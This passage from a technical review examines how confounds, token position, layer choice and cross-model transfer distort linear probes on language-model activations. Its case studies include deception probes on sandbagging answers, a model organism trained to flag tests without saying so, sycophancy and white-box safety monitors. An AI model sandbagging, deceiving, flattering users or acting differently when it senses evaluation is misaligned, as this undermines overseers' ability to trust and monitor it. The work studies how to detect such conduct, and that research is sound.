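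Their other evidence is independent of the regression but limited. They compared each of the model's written answers with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended kind 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. They treat this as barely above chance and infer that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. The difference is small, but with 750 answers it is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck, though it could come from the subject matter of the questions. A steering experiment, which tests whether the directions affect behaviour, found no significant effect but used at most 15 questions.

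Neither the 100% nor the 33.5% shows whether Qwen represents the three kinds of reasoning separately. Testing that would require questions whose source doesn't predict their label, such as questions from one benchmark that require different kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues recommend this for future work.

### Predicting whether code will be correct

Residualisation is more useful when the covariate only partly predicts the label. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. The label was whether the code the model went on to write passed the task's tests, which it did in 40.1% of cases.

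Prompt length was a plausible confound. In each of 50 random splits into training and test data, Di Cicco used only the training tasks to regress all 2,560 activation coordinates on the number of prompt tokens and to choose the layer.

| Predictor | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on original activations | 0.881 |
| Probe on residuals | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Unlike removing source in the study of reasoning modes, removing length could have either eliminated the probe's signal or left most of it intact. If the signal had come only from length, the probe's AUROC on the residuals should have fallen to about 0.5. It fell by 0.039, so most of the signal does not depend linearly on length.

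Part of the 0.039 may be genuine signal that happened to correlate with length, like the property coordinate's losses in the earlier table, so it can't be treated as the share of the probe's performance that was spurious. The result also covers only one model and one covariate. Di Cicco did not remove vocabulary or difficulty, which has three levels in these tasks, so the probe may have recognised easy problems by their wording.

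### What a linear regression leaves behind

Linear regression removes only the linear part of a covariate's influence. Suppose that short, medium and long prompts are equally common and coded as −1, 0 and 1, and that one coordinate of the activations equals the square of this code, so it is 0 for medium prompts and 1 for the others. This coordinate is uncorrelated with the length code because it is equally high for short and long prompts, so the regression subtracts only its mean. If all the positive examples are medium and all the negative ones are short or long, a linear probe on the residuals can separate them perfectly using this coordinate, which depends only on length.

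The obvious fix is to add columns to C for the square of the length, its logarithm, or a set of length ranges. Snoek and colleagues mention nonlinear regression as another option. Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that a more flexible regression can overfit, which means it matches part of the activations by chance and removes signal unrelated to the covariate.

Di Cicco addressed this problem by fitting nonlinear models to prompt length alone. A random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network had AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.657, no better than logistic regression. Even a probe that recovered length exactly from the residuals should therefore reach only about 0.66 by using it, so leftover traces of length are unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.842. This argument works only for covariates that are weak predictors of the label in every form.

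### How removal can add information

With nonlinear classifiers, regressing out a covariate can add information about it to features that contained none. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Confound-Leakage* by using the label as its own confound. Regressing it out should remove every trace of the label, so performance should fall to chance.

They tested this on data about which bank customers sign up for a savings product. A small decision tree had an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after they regressed the label out of the features. They then shuffled each feature, which destroyed any real connection with the label. The tree's AUROC was 0.52 on the shuffled features and 0.98 after the same regression, so the regression itself must have produced that performance.

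For example, suppose a binary feature equals 1 for 52% of positive examples and 50% of negative ones. Regressing the label out of the feature subtracts each class's average from its values.

| Original value | Residual, positive example | Residual, negative example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.52 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The original feature barely predicted the label, but the residual determines it exactly. A decision tree can place cut-offs between these four values and classify every example correctly. Logistic regression does not learn to do this because the class averages are equal, which makes its best weights zero. It failed on the reasoning data for the same reason. Hamdan and colleagues also think linear models probably can't exploit such small differences.

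Most probes are linear, which limits the risk of leakage. The risk is greater for probes built as small neural networks. Removing the label improved this type of classifier on seven of Hamdan and colleagues' ten benchmark datasets. Rounded and heavily skewed features were especially prone to leakage. Activations from a model that runs in a 16-bit number format may therefore be vulnerable because they are rounded, and sparse autoencoder features may be vulnerable because they are heavily skewed, with most being zero most of the time.

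Leakage also occurs with ordinary confounds. Hamdan and colleagues tried to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings while controlling for age, sex, education and depression. These controls raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. Controlling for depression alone gave 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when they shuffled the speech features first. A clinic using this classifier might have diagnosed people with ADHD because they were depressed. The shuffling test takes little enough compute to run whenever residualisation improves a score.

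### When the covariate depends on the property

Whether to remove a covariate at all depends on why it goes with the label.

| Reason for the correlation | Example | Effect of removing the covariate |
|---|---|---|
| How the researcher collected the data | Test questions come from a source with longer prompts | Removes the artefact, along with any property signal that correlates with it |
| The covariate contributes to the property | Longer programming problems are harder to solve | Removes part of what makes the label true |
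| The covariate results from the property | Deceptive answers run longer because they include invented details | Removes a trace of the property |

Removing covariates can remove too much, a problem statisticians call over-control. This is a particular risk with covariates measured after the activation. Sahoo and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt but included the length of the model's response among their covariates. If deduction leads the model to write longer answers, removing response length also removes part of the difference between deduction and the other kinds of reasoning.

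Regression on a consequence can also create a signal, even for a linear probe. Suppose that y is 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, that t is 1 for complicated topics and −1 for simple ones, and that the two are independent. Both make answers longer, so length is y + t. A coordinate that encodes only the topic starts with an AUROC of 0.5 for deception. Regressing it on length gives a slope of ½, so the residual is

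t − ½(y + t) = ½(t − y)

The residual now carries information about the label. It is −1 or 0 for deceptive answers and 0 or 1 for honest ones, so a linear probe that treats lower values as more deceptive has an AUROC of 0.875. Fitting the regression separately in each fold does not help, because the error is in the choice of covariate. Restricting C to features that exist before the model writes anything avoids this form of the problem for probes on prompt activations.

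### Alternatives to residualisation

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling for effects of confounding variables on machine learning predictions*, argue that adjusting each input separately is insufficient, because a classifier can learn confounding information that such a regression does not remove. They leave the inputs alone and adjust the finished predictions. This divides a model's performance into a part that the confounds can explain and a part that is independent of them. A simple version of the second part resembles Hewitt and colleagues' gain over a baseline, but with the probe's score in place of the activations:

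gain = R²(covariates + probe's score) − R²(covariates)

where R² is the share of the label's variance that a regression explains, using the probe's scores on held-out examples. In the earlier case with ρ = 0.6, the covariate alone explains 36% of the variance. The noisy property coordinate explains 50% on its own, and the two together explain 61%, for a gain of 25 points. So half of what that coordinate predicts is independent of the covariate. For the covariate coordinate, which explains 18% on its own, the gain is zero.

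The adjustment works on one number per example instead of thousands of coordinates, so there are far fewer places where a nonlinear trace of the covariate could go unnoticed. In Dinga and colleagues' real and simulated data, it controlled for confounds correctly even where adjusting the inputs produced false positives. It can't separate the label from the covariate when the two coincide, but it makes the problem obvious. In the study of reasoning modes, the covariates alone would have explained 100% of the variance, so the probe could not have explained any more.

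Another approach changes the regression so that it removes less. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware confounding adjustment versus linear residualization*, includes the label in the regression alongside the covariate and then subtracts only the covariate's part. For the coordinate ay + bc, this leaves ay instead of a(y − ρc), so the property keeps its full strength. Adjusting the test activations requires their covariates but not their labels. Chaibub Neto finds this method more stable than residualisation when the relationship between confound and label changes between training and test data. As ρ approaches 1, however, fewer examples let the regression separate the two contributions, and at ρ = 1 none do.

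Researchers can also leave the activations unchanged and choose a test set in which the covariate and the label are independent. Chyzhyk and colleagues' algorithm builds such a set by repeatedly removing examples and returning them to the training data. In their age study, the error on these test sets was 5.08 years, compared with 7.26 when the ages were shuffled, so the scans contained information about age beyond head movement, although residualisation had suggested that they contained none. The method needs enough examples in which the covariate and the label disagree, and if those examples are easy to classify, the score will be too high.

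### Predicting activations from competing features

The regression in residualisation predicts activations from covariates, and researchers usually discard those predictions. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, make them the object of study. Their encoding probe predicts a model's activations from several sets of features at once, including the property of interest. They then leave out one set at a time and refit the regression. The measure is the unexplained variance,

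UV = 1 − R²

and a feature set's contribution is the rise in UV when it is missing. Features that merely duplicate others contribute nothing, because the others can take over.

An ordinary probe can't compare features in this way. On the speech model wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues' ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the activations are mainly about the speaker. In the encoding probe, leaving out the features for speech sounds raised UV more than leaving out the speaker's identity. After Shen and colleagues trained the model further to recognise speakers, the order reversed in the upper layers. Speaker identity then accounted for nearly all the variance that the features could explain, although an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from those layers.

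Shen and colleagues also addressed the old dispute over whether probes for grammar just recognise words. In BERT, a 2018 text model, UV rose when they left out the grammatical features, even though word vectors remained among the predictors. So word identity, as those vectors measure it, does not account for all the grammatical information. Leaving out the word vectors raised UV more, but they advise caution about such rankings because a feature set with more columns or richer content has an advantage.

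In the study of reasoning modes, this method would have shown that the data can't separate the kind of reasoning from source. Leaving out either one would not have changed UV, because the other duplicates it, but leaving out both would have. The fall from 100% to 33.5%, by contrast, looked like evidence for one of them.

However, a property that contributes little to the variance can still be important. In the made-up activations from the start, format was 0 or 5 and deception was 0 or 1. If all four combinations are equally common, deception accounts for under 4% of the variance, yet a probe can decode it perfectly.

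## How the choice of token, layer and pooling changes the result

Every test so far uses only some of the thousands of activations a model computes for each prompt. The choice of token, layer and pooling determines which confounds can affect the probe, and changing it can move a score from above chance to below it, or the reverse.

### What each token position can contain

Most language models use causal attention, which lets each position draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activation at token t in layer ℓ therefore depends only on the text up to that token:

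h(t, ℓ) = f_ℓ(x₁, x₂, …, x_t)

The prompt comes before the response, so the position also determines how much of the response can influence the probe.

| Extraction point | Text it can reflect | Possible confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The whole prompt and none of the response | Cues in the prompt |
| First response token | The prompt and the first token of the response | The opening word, such as "Sure" or "Sorry" |
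| Answer token, such as an option letter | The prompt, any reasoning before the answer, and the answer | Which option the model chose |
| Mean over the response | The prompt and the whole response | Length, layout and wording of the response |

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) predicts how a model will respond to 100 prompts that set values against each other. It uses the activation at the last prompt token, where the only wording that can help a probe is the prompt's. This position is easy to confuse with the first response token. The activation at the last prompt token produces the first word of the response, while the activation at the first response token already has that word as its input. If a model starts its refusals with "Sorry", a refusal probe at the first response token only has to recognise that word.

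A probe just before the answer can also succeed by decoding what the model is about to output. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) studied models that take images and text and generate a few vectors, called latent tokens, before answering a multiple-choice question. In the baseline model, a probe predicted the answer letter with 69.1% accuracy from the state that produces the answer, compared with 32.5% from the last latent token. The higher score is unsurprising, since the model's output layer computes the answer from that same state. Across five versions of the model, the probe's accuracy on that state correlated at 0.98 with the model's own accuracy on a visual search benchmark.

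The main alternative to using a single token's activation is to average activations across tokens. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), for example, fits probes on either the activation at a chosen token, which can reflect all the text before it, or the mean over all tokens.

### How averaging brings in length

Suppose one token in a response adds 6 to a probe's score and every other token adds 0. The average score is 0.6 for a 10-token response and 0.1 for a 60-token response, although the signal is the same. Repeated layout tokens have a similar effect because they contribute to the average in proportion to their number.

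*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a case in which averaging does nothing except add length. Some probes use contrast pairs, and score a claim by the difference between the activations for two versions of it. If the versions differ only in their last token, causal attention makes all the earlier activations identical, so they cancel:

(1/L) Σ h_t⁺ − (1/L) Σ h_t⁻ = (h_L⁺ − h_L⁻) / L

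L is the number of tokens, and + and − mark the two versions. The averaged difference is the last-token difference divided by the length of the claim. On 5,030 true and false statements, the two differences pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99999 (1 means identical directions).

Removing the division raised the AUROC by 0.022 for probes built from the difference between class averages. On the same statements, the share that such a probe classified as true fell from 66% to 55%. None of the paper's conclusions changed, but a study with a stronger link between length and label could reach different conclusions depending on this choice.

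Rounding error can also cause a gap between pooling rules. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes on averaged activations at first scored near chance because they ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The probe computed a score in the thousands for each class, and the two scores differed by only about 1. Above 1,024, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are at least 8 apart, so rounding erased the difference. Switching to a 32-bit format fixed the problem.

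### A deception probe under two pooling rules

An experiment from September 2026 tested whether pooling could help explain why deception probes trained on role-playing responses had ranked sandbagging responses in reverse. The AUROCs had been between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models tested. The role-playing responses were free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging responses were structured multiple-choice answers. Because the probes used the average over the whole response, this difference in format could have affected the scores.

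To test this, the experimenter replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer. The experimenter first explored Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and used a selection rule on the Llama-3.1-8B data to choose the last four response tokens as the alternative to whole-response pooling. The experimenter froze the protocol, including the main comparison, before analysing Llama-3.2-3B. For each pooling rule, the experimenter trained a separate logistic regression on 287 role-playing examples and used it to score the same 912 sandbagging examples, both with their original responses and with the fixed-sentence replacements.

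| Pooling rule | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Even without the template, switching from the whole response to the last four tokens raises the AUROC from well below chance to slightly above it.

An AUROC of 0.221 is a fairly strong ranking in reverse, while 0.428 is close to chance. The template therefore removed most of the signal that the whole-response probe was using, rather than helping it detect deception. That signal could have been format, but the template also deleted the reasoning in the original responses, so the experiment can't separate format from content. The labels still described the original responses, and the fixed sentence need not express deception.

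The result may also be specific to these models. On Gemma, the template made almost no difference under whole-response pooling. The confirmation model is from the same family as the exploratory Llama model and was already used in the earlier study of reversed rankings. The interval includes uncertainty about the test examples but not about the fitted probes. The experimenter later corrected an error in how the training responses were formatted, which only reduced the difference from 0.400 to 0.395.

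Data source is a more serious problem. Most of the deceptive examples came from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and most of the honest ones from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A score based only on a question's dataset had an AUROC of 0.946, far above anything in the table. The template had the same opposite effects within each dataset, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 21 deceptive MMLU examples and 29 honest WMDP examples are too few to rule out source as an explanation.

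*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) fitted deception probes to Llama-3.3-70B under many combinations of settings and found that the choice of tokens explained very little of the variance in performance.

| Setting | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| System prompts used to produce honest and deceptive examples | 71.0% |
| Layer | 5.8% |
| Training dataset | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.3% |

The two results are compatible. A setting's share of the variance depends on how much the other settings vary, and the choice of system prompt made a very large difference here. The study's pooling options were also limited to the first five or ten tokens, all but the last five or ten, and the markup tokens of the chat format, so it did not test pooling over only the last few words of a response.

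### Moving the reading by a few tokens

A correction in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* shows the effect of moving the probed position by only a few tokens. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a question followed by either a short-term or a long-term choice, and trained probes to distinguish the two. They first used the last token of the formatted prompt, which is the same line break in every prompt, and then switched to the last token of the choice.

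| | Line break | Last token of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | About 93% | 99.2% |
| Length of the steering vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |

The steering vector is the difference between the average activations for long-term and short-term choices. The researchers describe the earlier vector as essentially noise, but a position that contained only noise would not support 93% accuracy, so attention must have carried much of the distinction forward to the line break. The improvement in accuracy equals about seven of the 120 test examples.

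Tokens that are identical in every prompt can be a reasonable choice. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly a model prefers one task over another. On Gemma-3-27B, they tried three such positions in the markup between the user's message and the model's reply, and the correlations between predicted and measured preferences were within 0.01 of each other. Averaging over the words of the task did visibly worse. They did not test the last word of the task on its own, so their results don't contradict the temporal-preference correction.

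### Evaluation awareness before and after reasoning starts

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, compared 11 extraction points within the same conversations. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a trait they want to study. This one, based on Qwen3.5-27B, learned to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each conversation.

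The team built ten probes on the original model and used them to predict the sign from the trained model's activations. The table gives median results over four datasets for the probe the team highlights. For comparison, the last column gives the 95th percentile of AUROC across 12 directions unrelated to evaluation.

| Extraction point | Probe | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the user's message | 0.551 | 0.659 |
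| Last token of the user's message | 0.508 | 0.645 |
| Just before the reasoning | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.609 | 0.662 |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.575 | 0.561 |
| 16 tokens into the response | 0.484 | 0.549 |

The signal was strongest just before the reasoning began, but even there it was no stronger than an unrelated direction could produce. The AUROC at that position also differed between datasets, which the median does not show. It was 0.794 on WildChat, a collection of user conversations, and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but 0.512 and 0.527 on the two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness.

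The probe's high score on BBH may reflect only the first word of the prompt. Every BBH prompt starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. The probe scored 0.979 on BBH at the first token of the user's message, where its input included at most one word of the problem. A high score later in the prompt could come from the same word, because attention can carry information about it to later tokens.

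The information may still have been present during the reasoning, despite the weaker scores. The highlighted probe learned its direction from tokens that precede certain sentences in the original model's reasoning, and a direction that works at one position may not work at another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a direction fitted at the last token of a text performed worse when it was used to score every token and the highest score was kept. The paper concludes that the direction does not transfer to other tokens, and notes that a direction fitted on all the tokens might have done better.

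### What layer curves can show

Researchers often fit a probe at every layer and plot the scores. Di Cicco's curve for code correctness peaks before the final layer and then declines. In Gilg and colleagues' curve for Gemma, the correlation is about 0.6 at layer 2, rises smoothly to a plateau around layers 26 to 35, and then falls slightly. Such a smooth curve does not identify a single layer at which the model computes its preference.

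Layer 0 is an especially useful control. It usually refers to the input embeddings, before any attention, so the vector at each position depends only on the token there. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 1B to classify short template sentences as positive or negative, averaging the activations over tokens. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 0, although none of the test adjectives had appeared in training. Words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the probe could classify "glorious" after learning from "wonderful". Perfect accuracy at layer 0 means that vocabulary alone can predict the label.

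Leung then changed the task so that "not" reversed the label.

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| wonderful | Positive |
| terrible | Negative |
| not wonderful | Negative |
| not terrible | Positive |

No linear probe on averaged word embeddings can classify all four phrases correctly, because the first two require "wonderful" to have a higher weight than "terrible", while the last two require the opposite. Accuracy was 50% at layer 0 and reached 100% by layer 8, so by then the model had combined the adjective with the negation.

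Gemma may not have learned to make that combination during training, since random layers can also make a label easier to read, as Alain and Bengio found. An untrained copy of the model would be a useful comparison. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, the largest advantage of a middle layer over the output was 0.202. The untrained copy's curve had the same shape, so the advantage came from the architecture, not training.

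A last-token probe can score highly at the embedding layer (layer 0) because of one word or punctuation mark. A probe in *MIRAGE* (2026) perfectly separated 20 malicious prompts from 20 benign ones at the embedding layer of Qwen-7B. When the researchers matched the last token across the two classes, the AUROC at that layer fell to 0.500, while probes at later layers still separated the classes. Shuffling the labels, which gave an AUROC of 0.487, had not revealed the problem.

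If every prompt ends with the same template token, that token's embedding is identical in every example, so a probe on it at layer 0 performs at chance whatever confounds the prompts contain. This probably explains a result in the temporal-preference study, where a probe for errors in a chain of reasoning was exactly 50.0% accurate at layer 0 and 82.3% accurate at layer 5. After attention, the template token can carry information about any word in the prompt, so accuracy could rise above 50% even if the probe uses only vocabulary. To test for this, researchers need to probe a representation that includes the prompt's words, such as the averaged input embeddings used as a text-only baseline.

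The corrected temporal-preference probe used a token that does vary between prompts, and its accuracy at layer 0 was about 80%. The researchers had kept explicit time words out of the data, but the last word of a choice could still hint at its time frame. They compared their scores with the 50% they got from shuffled labels and concluded that the signal reflects a learned temporal concept. However, the high accuracy at layer 0 suggests that much of the signal comes from wording. Some studies use "layer 0" for the output of the first layer. If this one does, one round of attention could also have contributed.

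### Choosing the layer without the test data

A researcher who tries every layer on the test data and reports the best one tends to overstate the probe's performance. Suppose the activations contain no information about the label, so the true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer. With 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, the measured AUROC varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If 30 layers varied independently, the best would score about 0.62 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation is usually smaller.

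Nested cross-validation avoids this by keeping the choice of layer away from the test data:

1. Set aside one fold of the data as the test fold.
2. Run a second cross-validation on the remaining data, trying every layer.
3. Refit the probe at the best layer on all the remaining data.
4. Score it once on the test fold, then repeat the procedure for the other folds.

The final average measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than that of any one layer. In Di Cicco's 50 splits, layer 30 was best in 16 and layer 29 in 13, so no single layer was clearly best.

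Other settings need the same protection. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses nested cross-validation to choose the penalty on large weights, and reruns the entire procedure 200 times at each layer with shuffled labels. If a researcher reports only the best layer, the fair comparison is with the best layer in each shuffled run.

The choice of layer inflates scores much more in some studies than in others. In the study of brain-recording models, choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had appeared to beat the output turned out to be worse. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found an average inflation of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

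*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, with differences of 0.005 and −0.026 between ordinary and nested cross-validation. But the nested version's inner loop selected only the number of dimensions the probe uses, which the ordinary version fixed at eight, so the comparison does not measure the inflation from picking the best layer.

Researchers who test on new datasets can choose the layer by cross-validation on the training data alone, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does. Using the new data for that choice can make a probe look more robust than it is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much performance drops when medical text changes from textbook style to other styles. The average drop was 0.080 when the researchers chose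 one layer using all the styles, and 0.160 when they chose it using only textbook text.

### When extraction points agree or disagree

If a result holds at several extraction points, it is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of layer, the identity of one token or the effect of length on an average. It could still come from a cue that attention spreads through the whole prompt. Devbunova's standard probe for evaluation awareness followed format at every layer the study reports in full, so agreement between layers did not show that the probe detected evaluation awareness. Results at nearby positions also add little independent evidence, since later tokens can copy information from earlier ones.

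Probes with similar scores can use different signals. Gilg and colleagues removed their probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well as the original on held-out tasks from familiar topics, but its performance collapsed on topics held out from training. Researchers can detect such differences by comparing the probes' directions and testing each probe on held-out prompt families.

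Results are harder to interpret when different token or pooling choices disagree. Heidari and colleagues tested for evaluation awareness in the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The last-token score had an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed around chance after that. When they averaged the score over tokens, the middle layers also separated test prompts from user conversations.

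The high score in the earliest layers could come from a surface cue near the end of the prompt. The averaged score could reflect evaluation awareness spread over many tokens, or differences in length and layout between the two kinds of prompt. Both scores came from directions fitted at the last token of short prompts, so a low score may only mean that the direction did not transfer. Fitting a separate probe at each point, on prompts matched for length and layout, would help distinguish these explanations.

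## Testing probes on model families they were not built on

A result that holds at several layers and token positions could still be specific to one model. Researchers check for this by testing models from other families, using two designs that are easy to confuse.

In replication, researchers run the same prompts on each new model, collect the activations, and fit and score a new probe. In transfer, they fit a probe on one model (the source) and apply it to another (the target) without refitting. Replication tests whether other models also carry a decodable signal. Transfer also requires the two models to arrange that signal in a similar way, so a failed transfer is not evidence that the target lacks the signal. Researchers need to fit a new probe on the target to find out.

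### Why transfer needs a map

A probe's weights are only meaningful in the coordinates of the model it was trained on. Activations have 2,048 coordinates in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so weights from one can't produce a score for the other. Even when two models have the same number of coordinates, nothing in training makes coordinate 17 mean the same thing in both. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates, but when Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, applied safety probes from each model directly to the other, the AUROC averaged 0.497, which is chance.

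One solution is a regression map. The researcher runs the same unlabelled texts through both models and finds the matrix M and vector b that best predict the source's activations from the target's:

h_source ≈ M h_target + b

Putting this into the probe's score gives

w·(M h_target + b) = (Mᵀw)·h_target + w·b

so the transferred probe has weights Mᵀw. If the target simply stores the source's first coordinate second and its second coordinate first, for example, a probe with weights (1, 0) becomes one with weights (0, 1). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fits such maps by ridge regression on neutral text, so the map cannot learn the labels. The transferred probe then works only to the extent that both models encode the property along directions that the map lines up.

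Relative representations avoid fitting a map. The researcher picks k anchor texts, runs them through both models, and describes every other text by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors:

r(x) = [θ(x, a₁), …, θ(x, a_k)], where θ(x, a) = arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (|h(x)| |h(a)|) )

This description has one angle per anchor, whatever the size of the model, and rotating the activation space doesn't change the angles. A probe fitted on these angles in one model can therefore score the angles from another.

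### Transfer within and between families

Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring angles, so they don't have to decide which layers correspond. In their safety task, six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered prompts from the BeaverTails and Toxic-chat datasets. Another model, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. Transferred probes averaged an AUROC of 0.849 between models of the same family and 0.808 between models of different families.

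Most of this difference seems to come from probes fitted on Mistral-7B, which transferred badly, with an average AUROC of 0.664. No other model among the six is from the Mistral family, so all the results for these probes count as cross-family. Leaving out these probes would raise the cross-family average to about 0.84. When Bakker and Louizos compared a group of Llama and Mistral models with a group of Qwen models, the averages were 0.812 within groups and 0.815 between them.

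Probes can also fail to transfer between models in the same family. On the MMLU knowledge test, a probe built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters performed near chance on one with 1 billion. The smaller model's probe scored 0.948 on the larger model, close to the 0.960 of the larger model's own probe.

Most of the six models shared a family with at least one other, so holding out one model usually did not hold out its whole family. Bakker and Louizos therefore took their probes, without changing them, and tested them on models from families not represented among the six. For each target model, they used the source probe that had done best on the other source models.

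| What the probe predicts | Held-out models in the original group | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to a trivia question | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| An unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| An unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| A correct solution to a mathematics problem | 0.780 | – | – | 0.524 |

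The mathematics task used a different original group, which already included OLMo and Gemma.

The trivia probes, whose label is the correct option and so is the same for every model, transferred to every new family. Results were mixed for the other labels, which depend on what the target model writes. The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the new models' answers were unsafe. On mathematics, a probe fitted on GPT-OSS itself had an AUROC of 0.785, so the signal was present, but the probes from other models did not detect it.

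### Predictions written down in advance

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) used a map that can rotate the activation space but not stretch it, fitted on 600 neutral sentences. The paper's six models come from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo), giving 30 ordered source-target pairs. The table shows results for the 12 pairs among the first four models, using probes built from the difference between class averages.

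| Label | Probe fitted on the target | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless prompt (hh-rlhf) | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe or safe prompt (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hard or easy mathematics problem | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Here too, the labels that transfer well are facts about the text. In this test, sycophancy means that the target model changes its answer to agree with the user, and models differ in when they do this. Alpman and Altun measured the effect of these differences by scoring the source model's probe on the source's own activations but against the target's labels. On prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' answers, the AUROC was 0.913 with the source's labels and 0.800 with the target's. Moving the probe to the target model lowered it only to 0.798, so nearly all of the loss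 came from the change in labels. On the full set of 300 prompts, the loss was smaller, and about two-thirds of it came from moving the probe.

The researchers wrote down criteria for success before running each analysis. Several predictions failed.

| Prediction | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probes transfer better if their weight lies in the directions that vary most across the neutral sentences | Rank correlation of at least 0.50 | 0.01 |
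| Logistic regression catches up with the simpler probe as training data grow | At least 3 of 4 tasks | 0 of 4 |
| A nonlinear map beats a rotation by at least 0.01 | At least 3 of 4 tasks | 0 of 4 |
| Adding up to 16 labelled examples from the target beats both transfer alone and a new probe by at least 0.01 | At least 3 of 4 tasks | 1 of 4 |

Other predictions met their criteria, including one that averaging probes from several source families would improve transfer. The first two failures ruled out possible reasons why the simplest probe transferred best. The tests gave more support to the explanation that logistic regression puts more weight on directions that vary little in the source, and that those directions match poorly between models.

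The failure of the nonlinear maps is surprising because they predicted the other model's activations more accurately than the rotation did. Ridge regression was also more accurate when fitted on 20,000 neutral sentences, explaining 66% of the variance in activations on new sentences, compared with 41% for a rotation with one overall scaling factor. Yet the probes it transferred had an average AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.891 for the rotation. Alpman and Altun attribute this to shrinkage. Regression reduces its error by shrinking directions that hardly vary in neutral text, and a probe may need those directions.

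Their rotation also beat relative representations, with a median AUROC of 0.820 against 0.712 when both used logistic regression. That comparison used neutral sentences as anchors for relative representations, whereas Bakker and Louizos had taken their anchors from each task's training data.

A successful transfer doesn't mean that two models use the same direction. On the mathematics problems, the rotated probe kept about 95% of the advantage over chance that the target's own probe had, but the cosine similarity between the two probes was only about 0.13. A failed transfer can come from details of the method. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from a small Pythia model to a larger one worked on most datasets but not on those about code and language. Refitting the probes on the same features restored their performance.

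### A signal that some models keep and others lose

Replication can also give mixed results. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) fitted a new probe on each model to predict the model's error on each next token of Wikipedia text. The probe's score is the rank correlation between its output and the model's error, after controlling for the model's confidence (the highest probability it gives any token) and the length of the activation vector. Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as no detectable signal.

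| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.263 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |

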